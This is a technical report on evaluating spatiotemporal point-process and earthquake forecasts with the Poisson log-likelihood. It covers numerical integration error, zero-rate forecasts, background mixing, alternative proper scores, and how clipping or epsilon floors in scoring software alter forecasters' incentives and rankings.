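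*Zero-Copy Semantic Contagion* (2026) uses the exact rate at each event but estimates the integral between two events from only the rate at the midpoint, and describes this estimate as unbiased. If the rate jumps at an event and then decays along a convex curve, the estimate is always too low.

The midpoint rule also makes the score improper in a way that could produce false discoveries. Suppose events really occur at a constant rate of 1, with no clustering at all. A flexible model that maximises the expected midpoint score would report a rate of

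$$\lambda(\tau) = \frac{e^{\tau}}{4\tau}$$

at time τ after the last event. To see this, note that the model earns log λ(τ) when a gap lasts τ, but pays for λ(τ) only when a gap lasts 2τ, since τ is then the midpoint. Balancing the two gives the formula. The rate is 2.8 at τ = 0.1 and grows without limit as τ approaches zero, so the model would seem to have discovered that every event triggers others. It would score 0.19 nats per event above the truth, although its exact mass is infinite. A model limited to simple exponential decay couldn't follow this curve closely, but it would still feel some pull towards it. Drawing the time at random within each gap removes the bias.

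### Integration in neural models

Most neural models of event times keep the rate positive by passing the network's output through a function that usually leaves no formula for the integral. *Deep spatio-temporal point processes* (2025), a review, identifies numerical integration as typically the most computationally demanding part of calculating the likelihood for general models. *Kronecker-Structured Nonparametric Spatiotemporal Point Processes* (2026) uses Gauss-Legendre quadrature along each of three axes, with points and weights chosen to integrate smooth functions very accurately. The number of points multiplies across the axes of space and time, so twenty per axis would make a grid of 8,000.

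*Learning Without Clocks* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured the remaining error for models of event times alone by comparing 20-point quadrature with a high-precision adaptive integral on online shopping sequences. Switching between the two methods changed the models' scores by up to 0.065 nats per event.

Mehrtens, Büttner and Stegle (2026), in *Flexible Intensities Matter*, found errors of a similar size. They used 100 integration points to evaluate models in which past events can raise or lower the rate. Increasing the number to 10,000, or to 3,000 on hospital data, changed the event-time part of the score by up to 0.08 nats per event but did not change the event-type part. In another comparison, two neural models scored −2.36 and −2.40 per event on Stack Overflow data, so an integration error of 0.08 could have reversed their order.

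The number of points can also affect whether training is stable. Mehrtens and colleagues ran one of those two models, SAHP, in an older software package where they had seen unstable training, and it scored −8.23 per event on the same data. In their own package, they trained it with 100 points and report that this stabilised the model.

A network whose integral is known by design avoids this problem. Zhou and Yu (2023), in *Automatic Integration for Spatiotemporal Neural Point Processes*, train a network to represent the integral and differentiate it to get the rate, so both terms of the score come from the same function. They report a particular advantage when the rate is sharply concentrated, which is when estimates from random points are noisiest.

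The integral must never decrease as the region or period grows, and earlier models of event times enforced this by restricting the network's structure. *Smooth Neural Point Processes via B-Splines* (2026) argues that such restrictions limit the model's flexibility and prevent it from computing the rate at many times in parallel. Its network instead predicts the heights of smooth, non-negative bumps with known integrals, and the rate is the sum of these bumps.

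Mehrtens and colleagues use straight line segments instead of smooth bumps. The integral of each segment has a simple formula. In their self-exciting models, they place the joints more densely just after an event, where the rate changes fastest. Wang and colleagues build the rate from squares and products of exponentially decaying quantities, which also have an exact integral. *Neural Spatiotemporal Point Processes* (2025), a survey, describes models that make the integral over space exact by placing simple kernels around points.

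An exact formula must still integrate over the right region. *Non-stationary spatio-temporal point process modeling for high-resolution COVID-19 data* simplifies its calculation by integrating Gaussian humps over the whole plane, which causes an error at the boundary. If a hump is centred on a straight border, half its mass lies outside the study area, where no events are counted, but the calculation subtracts all of it from the score. This lowers the score of a forecast with high rates near the border, even if those rates are correct. For a region made up of rectangles, the error-function formula avoids this error.

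## What should happen when an event falls where the forecast rate was zero?

A single event where the forecast rate was zero takes the whole Poisson score to minus infinity, even if the integral is exact and however well the forecast did elsewhere. A cell with forecast count *m* and *k* observed events contributes *k* log *m* − *m* to the score. As *m* shrinks towards zero, this contribution approaches 0 if the cell stays empty and minus infinity if an event occurs there. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, state the resulting rule that a forecast of zero receives no penalty if no event occurs and an infinite penalty if any does. The same rule applies to the rate at a point.

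A forecaster gains almost nothing by forecasting zero instead of a small positive rate. Suppose the true expected count in a quiet area is 0.001 per test period. In about 999 periods out of 1,000, no event occurs, and a forecast of zero scores 0.001 nats higher than the true rate would. In the remaining period, an event occurs and the forecast of zero scores minus infinity. Its expected score is therefore also minus infinity, so a forecaster should report zero only when certain that no event will occur.

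Tiny rates cause a similar problem. An event scores 13.8 nats lower where the rate is 10⁻⁶ than where it is 1, and 27.6 nats lower where the rate is 10⁻¹². *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* gives an example from a test on the years 1989 to 1993. Three earthquakes struck close together where the catalogue had shown little or no earlier activity. A forecast made by smoothing past earthquakes gave a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ earthquakes per cell there over five years, while a uniform forecast gave 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The smoothed forecast scored 3.8 nats lower than the uniform one on each earthquake, or 11.3 nats lower in total, and the paper attributes the smoothed forecast's poor score in that period to these three events.

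### Is an infinite penalty fair?

A forecaster who gives a rate of zero is saying that an event cannot happen, and is wrong if one does. A forecaster who meant only "very unlikely" could have given a rate of 10⁻⁹ and lost 20.7 nats for the event. An emergency planner who believed the zero would have had no reason to prepare.

The record of events can be wrong. If an analyst misplaces one epicentre by a few kilometres and it lands in a cell where the forecast rate was zero, the forecast loses the comparison because of that entry alone, even if it did better on every other earthquake.

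Holliday, Nanjo and colleagues (2005) objected to this sensitivity in *Earthquake forecasting and its verification*. In their example, one forecast gets 99 out of 100 events exactly right but gives the last one zero probability, while another gives zero probability to all 100, and both score minus infinity. They proposed turning each forecast into a map of hotspots and counting the hits and false alarms, which avoids infinite penalties but discards the forecast rates.

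Zechar and Zhuang (2014), in *A parimutuel gambling perspective to compare probabilistic seismicity forecasts*, recall a milder version of the example. Forecast A gives very large probabilities to 99 earthquakes and an extraordinarily small one to the hundredth, while Forecast B gives intermediate probabilities to all 100. They write that one would instinctively prefer A, although the likelihood ratio favours B.

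A small positive rate at the last earthquake can decide a close comparison, but only a zero or a rate extremely close to zero can overturn a large lead. Suppose both forecasts have the same total and A's rate is twice B's at each of the 99 earthquakes. A then leads by 68.6 nats, and B overtakes it only if B's rate at the last earthquake is more than 6 × 10²⁹ times A's. If A's rates are only 10% higher than B's, the lead is 9.4 nats and a ratio of about 12,500 is enough.

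One answer to the complaint about bad records is that the scorer tests the forecast against a catalogue, so the forecaster should predict the events that will appear in the catalogue, errors included. If one record in a thousand has an effectively random location, the true rate of recorded events is positive everywhere in the region. Even a forecaster who is quite sure that a stretch of crust is inactive shouldn't report a rate of zero for it.

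This seems a good enough reason to keep the rule, but the result isn't very informative. Most zeros come from the way somebody built or stored the forecast, and a score of minus infinity doesn't distinguish these from zeros that come from a bad theory. If two forecasts both score minus infinity, the difference between their scores is undefined. The scorer can still report how many events fell on zeros under each forecast, along with the score on the remaining events. That score is useful for diagnosis but unsafe for ranking, because it leaves out each forecast's worst failures.

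### Where zero rates come from

A forecast rate of zero can easily arise in several ways. Brehmer and colleagues remark that forecasts of zero do not occur in typical practice, which may be true of the Italian models they tested.

The simplest way to end up with zero rates is to forecast from raw historical counts. For their comparison forecast, Holliday and colleagues counted the earthquakes of magnitude 3 and above in each box since 1932 and divided by the count in the busiest box, so any box without such an earthquake got zero. They used these values only to choose hotspots, but a modeller who rescaled them into rates would incur an infinite penalty if an earthquake then fell in a box with a zero.

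*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) avoids zero rates by giving a cell with no past events a fixed rate of 0.1 events per week. The replacement rate needs some thought too, because 0.1 per week lowers the Poisson score by 5.2 nats for every year the cell stays empty. A rate of 0.001 per week would lower it by 0.05 nats a year, and would score only 4.6 nats less than the higher rate for an event that did occur.

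Smoothing past earthquakes usually gives empty cells a rate above zero, unless the smoothing kernel is cut off at some distance. According to *Statistical earthquake focal mechanism forecasts* (2013), Kagan and Jackson's 1994 forecasts spread each past earthquake's contribution in inverse proportion to distance, but set it to zero at very long distances.

A Gaussian hump is positive at every distance from its centre, but a computer rounds it to zero far enough out. In double precision, exp(−*r*²/2σ²) becomes exactly zero about 39 standard deviations from the centre. In single precision, which neural networks often use, this happens at about 14. For a hump with a standard deviation of 1.9 km, like the one around a magnitude 5 earthquake in the Italian aftershock model, these distances are 73 km and 27 km. Software can avoid the problem by calculating the log of each hump and adding the humps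 on the log scale.

Rounding in a data file does more damage. If a forecaster saves expected counts to two decimal places, every count below 0.005 becomes zero. The uniform California forecast of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per cell would become a forecast that no earthquake can happen anywhere.

Forecasts made by simulation give a rate of zero to any cell where no simulated event landed. If the model's expected count in a cell is 10⁻⁵ and the modeller runs 10,000 simulations, the cell has about a 90% chance of staying empty in all of them. The pseudo-likelihood test in *EarthquakeNPP* uses cell rates estimated from simulations, so an earthquake in a cell with no simulated events would score minus infinity unless the software replaces the zero with a positive rate.

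Masked areas need different treatment because the modeller has made no forecast there. RELM let modellers mask parts of the map, and many did. Some forecast only southern California, and others left irregular holes. Zechar and Zhuang show a sample of the file format in which a masked bin has an expected count of 0.00 and a separate flag marking it to be ignored. If the software uses the count without checking the flag, the modeller would get an infinite penalty for an event in a bin they did not forecast. The scorer should compare two forecasts only in bins that both cover.

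### Counts that no simulation produced

A forecast that uses simulations to give a full distribution of counts can assign zero probability to the observed count even when its expected count is well above zero. This happens if, for example, no simulation produced more than 40 earthquakes and 60 occurred. The Poisson formula, with the mean of the simulated counts as its rate, would give the same forecast a finite score.

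Li, Zhang and Sornette (2025), in *Design and Implementation of a ~25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China*, examined how much the treatment of these counts matters. They compared two ETAS models of the Sichuan-Yunnan region, one with a uniform background rate and one with a background rate that varied by location. For each of the 288 months from 2000 to 2023, they fitted both models to earlier earthquakes and ran 100,000 simulations. They scored the forecasts for five minimum magnitudes from 3 to 5 and on six grids, which ranged from triangular cells of 195 square kilometres to a single cell covering the whole region.

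Within the simulated range, they smoothed the distribution of counts and took the log of the probability at the observed count. Beyond the largest simulated count, they tried three treatments:

- fit a power law to the top 30% of the simulated counts and extend it to the observed count
- assign a fixed probability of one over the square of the number of simulations, which is 10⁻¹⁰
- exclude the cell from the score

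At magnitude 3, counts fell beyond the simulated range in at most about 1.2% of cases on any grid. But for minimum magnitudes from 3 to 4, the varying model's total advantage over the constant one differed markedly between the three treatments. The power law usually gave the largest advantage, though at magnitude 3 the fixed probability gave a larger one on four of the six grids. The varying model stayed ahead for magnitudes 3 and 3.5, and for the region as a whole, so in those settings the treatment mainly affected the size of its advantage. In other settings, the results were often too noisy to separate the models.

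Li and colleagues argue that the varying model's larger advantage under the fixed probability is an artifact. If the observed count exceeds both models' simulated ranges, both get 10⁻¹⁰, so the month doesn't distinguish them. If it exceeds only one model's range, that model gets 10⁻¹⁰ while the other keeps its smoothed probability. The varying model tends to simulate more extreme counts after large earthquakes, so it is more often the one that keeps its smoothed probability. Exclusion has a related fault, because it drops months when only one model is out of range, which is when the models differ most. Li and colleagues reject both treatments and recommend the power law, which ETAS theory predicts for the tail and which fits their simulated counts well.

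*Embracing Data Incompleteness for Better Earthquake Forecasting* (2021) also ran 100,000 simulations per model and set a "water-level" likelihood for counts above the simulated maximum. If that level is the same for both models, the same objection applies.

The power law also has a weakness, as Li and colleagues' figures for May 2008 show. The magnitude 8 Wenchuan earthquake and its aftershocks raised that month's earthquake count far above the count in any simulation from either model. The table gives the base-10 log of the probability that each model assigned to the observed number of earthquakes of magnitude 3 and above in the whole region. The last column gives the difference in nats.

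| Share of simulated counts used in the fit | Constant background | Varying background | Advantage of varying background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | −15.49 | −23.43 | −18.3 |
| Top 20% | −18.04 | −18.43 | −0.9 |
| Top 30% | −19.37 | −17.28 | 4.8 |
| Top 40% | −16.07 | −15.30 | 1.8 |
| Top 50% | −12.30 | −12.10 | 0.5 |

Li and colleagues chose 30% because it was the smallest share that produced an estimate for both models at every magnitude. They conclude that the probabilities were extremely small but not zero, whichever share is used. That is true, but which model did better that month depends on the share. All of these probabilities are also far below 10⁻¹⁰, so the fixed "minimum" penalized both models much less than the extrapolation did.

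Running more simulations would help only up to a point. As Li and colleagues note, an ETAS model doesn't represent the slow loading of individual faults, so a great earthquake with no precedent in the fitted data may be nearly missing from the simulations, no matter how many are run. In that case, the terrible score reflects a real flaw in the model.

### Mixing in a background rate

A forecaster can prevent the problem before the test begins. Take a background rate *b*(*x*) that is positive everywhere, such as a uniform one, and give it a small share α of the forecast:

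$$\lambda_\alpha(x) = (1-\alpha)\,\lambda(x) + \alpha\, b(x)$$

Both parts are non-negative, so the mixture is at least as large as either of them alone. At any event, therefore,

$$\log\lambda_\alpha(x) \ge \log\lambda(x) + \log(1-\alpha) \quad\text{and}\quad \log\lambda_\alpha(x) \ge \log b(x) + \log\alpha$$

The first inequality gives the price. Let Λ be the original forecast's total and *B* the background's. Mixing changes the mass term by α(*B* − Λ), so for *N* events

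$$S(\lambda) - S(\lambda_\alpha) \le -N\log(1-\alpha) + \alpha(B-\Lambda)$$

If the background has the same total as the forecast, the last term is zero. With α = 0.01, the score then falls by at most about 0.01 nats per event, or about 0.31 nats in total for the 31 earthquakes in RELM's five-year test.

The second inequality limits how much any one event can lower the score. At α = 0.01, the mixture's log rate is never more than 4.6 nats below the background's. Its disadvantage against a rival forecast also depends on the rival's rate. With 1% of the uniform California forecast mixed in, every cell has at least 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ expected earthquakes, so a rival with a rate of 0.13 in the cell that was hit would gain up to 11.5 nats on the mixture. That is a heavy loss for one epicentre that may be misplaced, but a better forecast can make it up elsewhere.

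For the three surprising earthquakes in the California test, a 1% share would have raised the smoothed forecast's rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ and added 1.1 nats in total to the log-likelihood. That gain would offset the mixture's loss at about 105 other earthquakes. A 10% share would have added 5.0 nats, enough to offset its larger loss of 0.105 nats per earthquake at about 47 others.

What should α be? Suppose a fraction *q* of events follow the background and fall where the main forecast is zero, while the rest follow the main forecast. If the two have equal totals, the part of the average score per event that depends on α is

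$$(1-q)\log(1-\alpha) + q\log\alpha$$

which is highest at α = *q*. The forecaster should therefore set α to the share of events they expect the main model to miss altogether. A rough guess will do. If the true share is 3% and the forecaster chooses 1%, the loss is only 0.013 nats per event. For a forecast made by simulation, one can run a fresh batch and count how many of its events land in cells that the earlier runs left empty, although this says nothing about earthquakes that the model cannot produce.

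Kagan and Jackson used this remedy in their long-term forecasts. *Testing long-term earthquake forecasts* (2008) describes a uniform background that contains 1% of the total earthquake rate, a share chosen ad hoc. ETAS already has similar protection if its background rate is positive everywhere.

Because the background rate is part of the forecast, the mass term penalizes it and the score remains proper. A floor that the scorer imposes afterwards can change the forecaster's incentives.

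### Scores with finite penalties

Another option is to use a score that can't reach minus infinity. The quadratic score, or squared error, is strictly proper for expected counts too, but its penalty for one event in a cell is only 1 if the forecast was zero and 0.998 if the forecast was 0.001.

Brehmer and colleagues applied both scores to five models for Italy in their 2024 paper, and a different model came first under each. LRWA, a weighted average of three others, was best under the Poisson score, with a penalty of 2.69 against 2.71 for LM. LM was best under the quadratic score, with 0.8407 against 0.8421 for LRWA. The worst of the five models was 12% worse than the best under the Poisson score, but only 0.7% worse under the quadratic score. These figures differ slightly from those in their earlier comparison because of a spatial correction.

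If a score gives only a finite penalty when an event falls where the forecast was zero, it can favour a forecast of zero over a positive forecast that is too high. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, study forecasts of the probability *p* that a bin will contain at least one earthquake. On average, the Brier score, the quadratic score for probabilities, ranks these forecasts by their distance from the true probability *p*\*, so it prefers zero to any forecast above 2*p*\*. If the true probability is 0.1%, which they consider comparable to estimates for a magnitude 5.5 earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster, a forecast of zero scores better on average than a forecast of 0.3%.

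Serafini and colleagues also rescaled a five-year forecast for Italy, treating the original as the truth. The Brier score ranked a version that was a thousand times too low above one that was four times too high, and the log score ranked them the other way round. They suggest that the log score may suit an alarm system, where overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous.

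Zechar and Zhuang proposed treating forecasts as bets. In their parimutuel gambling score, each forecaster stakes one unit on every bin, putting *p* on an earthquake and 1 − *p* on none. The forecasters then split the whole pot in proportion to what they staked on the actual outcome. With *k* forecasters, each can lose at most one unit per bin and win at most *k* − 1. When there are two forecasters, one whose probability for the outcome was ten times the other's wins 0.82 units, and one whose probability was a million times the other's wins just under one unit.

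An older version scores each forecast against a fixed reference model that sets the odds. A forecaster can still lose at most one unit on a bin, but the possible winnings are unlimited, so one success to which the reference model gave a probability near zero can dominate the result.

Using the parimutuel score barely changed the rankings of the RELM forecasts. Helmstetter and colleagues' forecast came first among the mainshock forecasts, as it had in earlier log-likelihood comparisons. Among the forecasts that included aftershocks, Holliday and colleagues' moved ahead of Helmstetter's, but the difference was not significant under either method.

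Serafini and colleagues prove that the parimutuel score is proper only when exactly two forecasts compete directly. With three or more, or when the scorer ranks forecasts by their winnings against a common reference, it is improper. If $\bar p$ is the average probability among the players, including the reference if there is one, forecaster *i* can expect to win

$$\frac{(p_i-\bar p)(p^*-\bar p)}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

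If the other forecasters overestimate the danger, so that $\bar p$ is above *p*\*, the second factor is negative and a forecaster scores better by reporting a probability further below the average. With many forecasters, one report hardly moves the average, so the best report is zero, even though the score was meant only to soften the penalty for tiny probabilities.

With a single reference, a forecaster can also win more by reporting zero than by reporting the true probability. If the true probability is 0.001 and the reference probability is 0.004, a forecaster who reports 0.001 wins 0.0009 units per bin on average, and one who reports zero wins 0.0010.

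Serafini and colleagues calculated how often this would lead to the wrong choice in a test with 10,000 bins, each with a true probability of 0.001. They compared the true forecast with one that gave a third of the true probability, and chose one only when a confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero. Using the log score, they would choose the true forecast 30% of the time and the low one 0.05% of the time. Using the gambling score, with a reference forecast of five times the true probability, they would choose the low forecast 33% of the time and the true one almost never.

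## How does clipping change the score and the forecaster's incentives?

Clipping raises every forecast rate below a small floor ε to ε, so no event can make the score minus infinity. If the forecaster clips before submitting, the floor is part of the forecast. If the scorer clips afterwards, the formula is no longer exactly the Poisson score, and a forecaster who knows the rule may be able to exploit it.

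How clipping affects the forecaster's best report depends on details that are easy to miss in code, such as whether the mass term uses the clipped rate or the original one. Take a single grid cell with true expected count *m*, forecast *r* and observed count *k*. Without any repair, the expected score is *m* log *r* − *r*, which is highest at *r* = *m*. The table shows the best report under each of five repairs, where e is about 2.718. These results were derived for this report from the expected score and are not published findings.

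| Repair | Score of the cell | Best report | Most the forecaster can gain over honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip in both terms | *k* log max(*r*, ε) − max(*r*, ε) | *m* (anything up to ε ties if *m* is below ε) | Nothing |
| Clip only inside the log | *k* log max(*r*, ε) − *r* | *m*, or 0 if *m* is below eε | ε |
| Add ε inside the log | *k* log(*r* + ε) − *r* | *m* − ε, or 0 if *m* is below ε | 0.33ε |
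| Clip, then rescale to the old total | Depends on the whole map | More than *m* where rates are high | Depends on the added mass |
| Ignore events where *r* = 0 | *k* log *r* − *r*, or 0 if *r* = 0 | *m*, or 0 if *m* is below e | 1 nat |

### Clipping in both terms

If the scorer clips the forecast first and uses the clipped values everywhere, the expected score is *m* log max(*r*, ε) − max(*r*, ε). When *m* is above ε, the expected score still peaks only at *r* = *m*. When *m* is at or below ε, every report from 0 to ε has the same expected score, *m* log ε − ε, and any higher report scores lower. An honest report is therefore always among the best, so the score is proper. It isn't strictly proper, because a forecast of zero gets the same score as any other forecast below ε.

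An honest forecaster does pay something for the repair. Compared with the unclipped score, the expected loss in a cell with *m* below ε is

$$\left(m\log m - m\right) - \left(m\log\varepsilon - \varepsilon\right) = m\log\frac{m}{\varepsilon} - m + \varepsilon$$

The loss in each cell is largest, at ε, when *m* is zero, and it falls steadily to zero as *m* rises to ε. These losses can add up on a fine grid, which can have millions of cells.

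### Clipping only inside the logarithm

To avoid log 0, programmers often apply a floor ε inside the logarithm but leave the mass term unchanged. Each event then scores at least log ε. A forecaster who reports zero gets the same credit for an event as one who reports ε, but incurs no penalty from the mass term.

For any report up to ε, the expected score is *m* log ε − *r*, so the best of these reports is zero, which scores *m* log ε. An honest report above the floor scores *m* log *m* − *m*. Reporting zero is better if

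$$m\log\varepsilon > m\log m - m, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad m < e\,\varepsilon$$

If forecasts are raised to a floor of 0.01 only inside the logarithm, a forecaster gets a better expected score by reporting zero wherever they believe the expected count is below about 0.027. For example, if they believe it is 0.02, reporting 0.02 has an expected score of −0.0982, while reporting zero has an expected score of −0.0921.

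If a forecaster expects *m* events in a cell and *m* is below the clipping floor ε, reporting zero instead of *m* raises the expected score by exactly *m*, because the event term stays the same and *m* is no longer subtracted. Above ε, the gain is *m*(1 − log(*m*/ε)), which falls to zero at *m* = eε. The gain in any one cell is never more than ε.

Small gains can add up over a large grid and many forecasts. The world had about 2.2 earthquakes of magnitude 5.15 and above per day between 2014 and 2019. Suppose half of them came from cells whose true daily count was below the floor. A forecaster who set all those cells to zero would score 1.1 nats a day more than one who reported the true counts, or about 400 nats a year.

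### Adding ε

Another practice is to replace log *r* with log(*r* + ε). The slope of the expected score with respect to *r* is then *m*/(*r* + ε) − 1, which is zero at *r* = *m* − ε. A forecaster who knows that the scorer will add ε therefore subtracts ε from *m* before reporting. If *m* is below ε, the slope is negative for all *r* ≥ 0, so the best report is zero.

Adding ε in the mass term as well lowers every forecast's score by ε in each cell. The best report is therefore still *m* − ε, and score differences between forecasts on the same grid stay the same.

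The incentive is weaker than with clipping inside the log. The largest gain is about 0.33ε per cell, at *m* = 0.76ε, and the gain falls to about ε²/(2*m*) when *m* is well above the floor. For cells with expected counts near 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁸, the gain is too small to notice.

There is a way to add ε without any reward for shading the forecast. parallelproj's *Exact vs. "safe epsilon" mode of the negative Poisson log-likelihood*, a documentation page for tomography software, describes a default mode that adds ε to the observed count as well as to the forecast. With higher scores being better, the formula is

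$$(k+\varepsilon)\log(r+\varepsilon) - (r+\varepsilon)$$

The expected score has slope (*m* + ε)/(*r* + ε) − 1, which is zero only at *r* = *m*, so the score is strictly proper for expected counts, even in cells where the true count is zero. It is also finite for every forecast.

The documentation includes a test of this on a simulated one-dimensional image of a bright point, blurred by a Gaussian. The simulation cut off the blur at seven standard deviations, but the reconstruction model cut it off at four, so the model predicted exactly zero in six bins that contained counts. With the exact likelihood, the first update produced infinite gradients and left 38 of the 61 pixels without a valid value, even though the algorithm had started from the true image. With ε added to both sides, the algorithm ran for 500 updates and recovered the point's brightness almost exactly.

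### Why some repairs reward honesty and others don't

These results follow a single rule. Suppose the scorer gives each event a credit *h*(*r*) and charges *c*(*r*) for the forecast. The expected score is *m h*(*r*) − *c*(*r*). For this to be level at *r* = *m*, whatever *m* is, the charge must satisfy

$$c'(r) = r\,h'(r)$$

Once the scorer has chosen the credit, only one charge, up to an added constant, gives forecasters no reason to misreport. If the credit is log *r*, that charge is *r*, as in the Poisson score. If the credit is log max(*r*, ε), it is constant below the floor, so the charge must be constant there too. The matching charge is max(*r*, ε), so the clipped rate has to appear in both terms. If the credit is log(*r* + ε), the charge has to be *r* − ε log(*r* + ε), which gives parallelproj's formula, apart from a constant.

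Brehmer and colleagues' description of proper scores also shows what is lost with each repair. In it, an official takes a protective measure if the expected number of earthquakes is above a threshold θ, equal to the measure's cost divided by its benefit per earthquake. The penalty at that threshold is zero if the forecast and the observed count are on the same side of θ. Otherwise it is the distance from the count to θ. Under mild conditions, every proper score for expected counts is a weighted sum of these penalties over all thresholds.

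The Poisson score gives a threshold θ a weight of 1/θ, so low thresholds get the most weight. Clipping the forecast at ε in both terms of the score keeps these weights for thresholds above ε and sets them to zero for thresholds below it. Adding ε to both the forecast and the count instead changes the weight to 1/(θ + ε), which approaches 1/ε as θ approaches zero.

Clipping matters for damaging earthquakes because their decision thresholds are very small in practice, as Brehmer and colleagues note. If an official would act at an expected count of 10⁻⁴ or more and the scorer clips at 10⁻³, forecasts of zero and 5 × 10⁻⁴ get the same score although they would lead to opposite decisions.

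### Rescaling after clipping

Clipping raises the forecast total. A scorer could restore the original total by multiplying all the clipped rates by a common factor, but this would also lower the rates that were right.

Suppose the active cells have a true total of *M* expected events, the other cells can have none, and clipping those cells adds a total of *Z*. An honest forecaster's active cells are scored at *M*/(*M* + *Z*) of their true rates. The forecaster can compensate by multiplying the active rates by some factor ρ before submitting. Writing *q* for *Z*/*M*, the rate that the scorer ends up using in an active cell is

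$$m\,\frac{\rho^2}{\rho+q}$$

The total after rescaling is still what the forecaster reported, ρ*M*. The part of the expected score that depends on ρ is therefore

$$M\left[2\log\rho - \log(\rho+q) - \rho\right]$$

and it is highest at

$$\rho = \frac{(1-q) + \sqrt{1+6q+q^2}}{2}$$

This is above 1 whenever *q* is positive, so overstating the high rates raises the expected score. With *M* = 4 and two quiet cells clipped at 0.1, *q* is 0.05 and the best report overstates the active cells by 4.6%, which gains only 0.004 nats. But if the floor adds as many expected events as the original forecast had, the best overstatement is 41% and the gain is 0.09 nats per true expected event.

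The rescaling also makes each cell's score depend on the forecast in every other cell. If a forecaster raises the rate near one fault, the scorer's factor changes, and so do the rescaled rates in all the other cells. That makes a map of where a forecast gained or lost points hard to interpret.

### Ignoring events where the forecast was zero

Removing the events that fall in cells with a forecast of zero is worse than any of the other repairs. Such a cell then adds zero to the score, however many events occur there. A forecaster who expects *m* events in a cell and honestly reports *m* has an expected score of *m* log *m* − *m* there, which is negative whenever *m* is below e (about 2.7). Forecasters therefore improve their expected score by reporting zero in any cell where they expect fewer than 2.7 events.

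In the four-cell example, a blank map would score 0 that week. Forecast A scored −1.92, and even the forecaster who knew the counts beforehand scored −0.70.

If the forecast gives rates instead of counts, the cutoff is e events per unit of area and time, so it depends on the units. Switching from square kilometres to square metres makes every rate a million times smaller, which could make a blank map the best report even for a region with dozens of events a week.

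### How the size of ε can decide a ranking

Even with a proper repair, the scorer must choose a number. Suppose forecast C is (2.5, 1.5, 0, 0) for the four cells of 1 square kilometre, and the week's events are (3, 0, 1, 0). Forecast B is again 1 in every cell. Both forecasts total 4.

C did well in cell 1, where three events earn it 3 ln 2.5 = 2.75 nats more than B. It also gave a rate of zero to cell 3, where an event occurred. Clipping in both terms gives C a score of

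$$S_C(\varepsilon) = 3\ln 2.5 + \ln\varepsilon - (4 + 2\varepsilon)$$

With ε = 0.1, C scores −3.75 and beats B, which scores −4. With ε = 0.01, C scores −5.88 and loses. The ranking changes near ε = 0.074, even though the forecasts and events stay the same.

The choice of repair can matter as much as the size of ε:

| Repair | C, ε = 0.1 | B, ε = 0.1 | C, ε = 0.01 | B, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
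| Clip in both terms | −3.75 | −4.00 | −5.88 | −4.00 |
| Clip only inside the log | −3.55 | −4.00 | −5.86 | −4.00 |
| Add ε inside the log | −3.44 | −3.62 | −5.84 | −3.96 |
| Add ε to forecast and count | −4.15 | −3.98 | −5.96 | −4.00 |
| Clip, then rescale | −3.75 | −4.00 | −5.88 | −4.00 |
| Ignore the event | −1.25 | −4.00 | −1.25 | −4.00 |

At ε = 0.1, B ranks first if the scorer adds ε to both the forecast and the count, and C ranks first under all the other repairs. Adding ε in this way is proper, and so is clipping in both terms, so we can't use propriety to decide which of these two wrong forecasts should rank first.

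A floor of 0.1 is far too high for most real forecasts, but lowering it doesn't remove the problem. Each time ε is divided by ten, C loses another 2.3 nats for the one event that occurred in a cell where it forecast zero. If C had led B by 20 nats on the other events, B would overtake it at a floor of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is well within the range that people use. Whenever one forecast has more events in its zero cells than its rival but does better elsewhere, the ranking reverses at some value of ε.

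I don't think there is a correct ε. The floor stands in for the forecaster's own estimate of how unlikely an event in that cell was. The forecaster should have supplied that estimate, and the scorer can only guess at it.

### The added mass depends on the grid

A floor of 10⁻⁶ expected events per cell adds up to 6.5 expected events on a global grid of 6.48 million cells. That hardly matters for a forecast covering several years and thousands of earthquakes. But a one-day forecast of earthquakes of magnitude 5.15 and above should average about 2.2, and the floor roughly quadruples that total. Applied every day for a year, the floor would total 2,365 expected earthquakes, while about 810 occur.

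The same floor would do little harm in California. Khawaja and colleagues report that 70% of the cells there had no earthquake of magnitude 2.5 or above between 2000 and 2015. If a forecast had zeros in all of these roughly 5,400 cells, a floor of 10⁻⁶ would add 0.005 expected events.

If two forecasts have zeros in the same cells, clipping adds the same mass to both, and the penalty for it cancels when their scores are compared. It doesn't cancel when one forecaster has left large areas at zero and the other has given them rates just above the floor. The added mass also makes a clipped forecast appear to predict too many events, so a test of the total count should use the forecast as submitted.

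A fixed floor per cell adds more expected events as the grid gets finer. If each global cell is split into four, a floor of 10⁻⁶ per cell adds 26 expected events instead of 6.5. Adding magnitude bins also increases the total, and with 200 million bins of place and magnitude, the same floor in each bin adds about 200 expected events.

The scorer can fix this by setting the floor as a rate κ per unit of area and time, and clipping each cell at κ times its volume *V*ᵢ. The added mass then can't exceed κ times the region's area times its duration, however fine the grid. A fixed floor per cell also sets a different minimum rate in different parts of the map. Cells of 0.1° by 0.1° at a latitude of 60° cover about half the area of those at the equator, so the same floor per cell is about twice as high per square kilometre. The difference can be much larger on a grid whose cells vary widely in size,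 such as a quadtree.

Clipping also causes a problem if the mass term comes from an exact formula, because the formula no longer gives the integral of the clipped field. Clipping only at the events avoids this but rewards forecasts of zero. It is easier to add a constant rate κ everywhere, which increases the integral by κ times the area times the duration. A modeller who does this before submitting has a proper forecast with an exact mass term.

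### What the floors in software do

Many packages apply a floor by default, and packages with similar options can adjust small forecasts differently. PyTorch's `PoissonNLLLoss` adds `eps`, which defaults to 10⁻⁸, to the forecast inside the logarithm but not in the mass term. MindSpore's function has the same name, parameter and default, but treats `eps` as a lower bound on the value inside the logarithm. An event where the forecast was zero adds 18.4 nats to the loss in both. If the forecast was 10⁻⁸, the event adds 17.7 nats in PyTorch and 18.4 in MindSpore.

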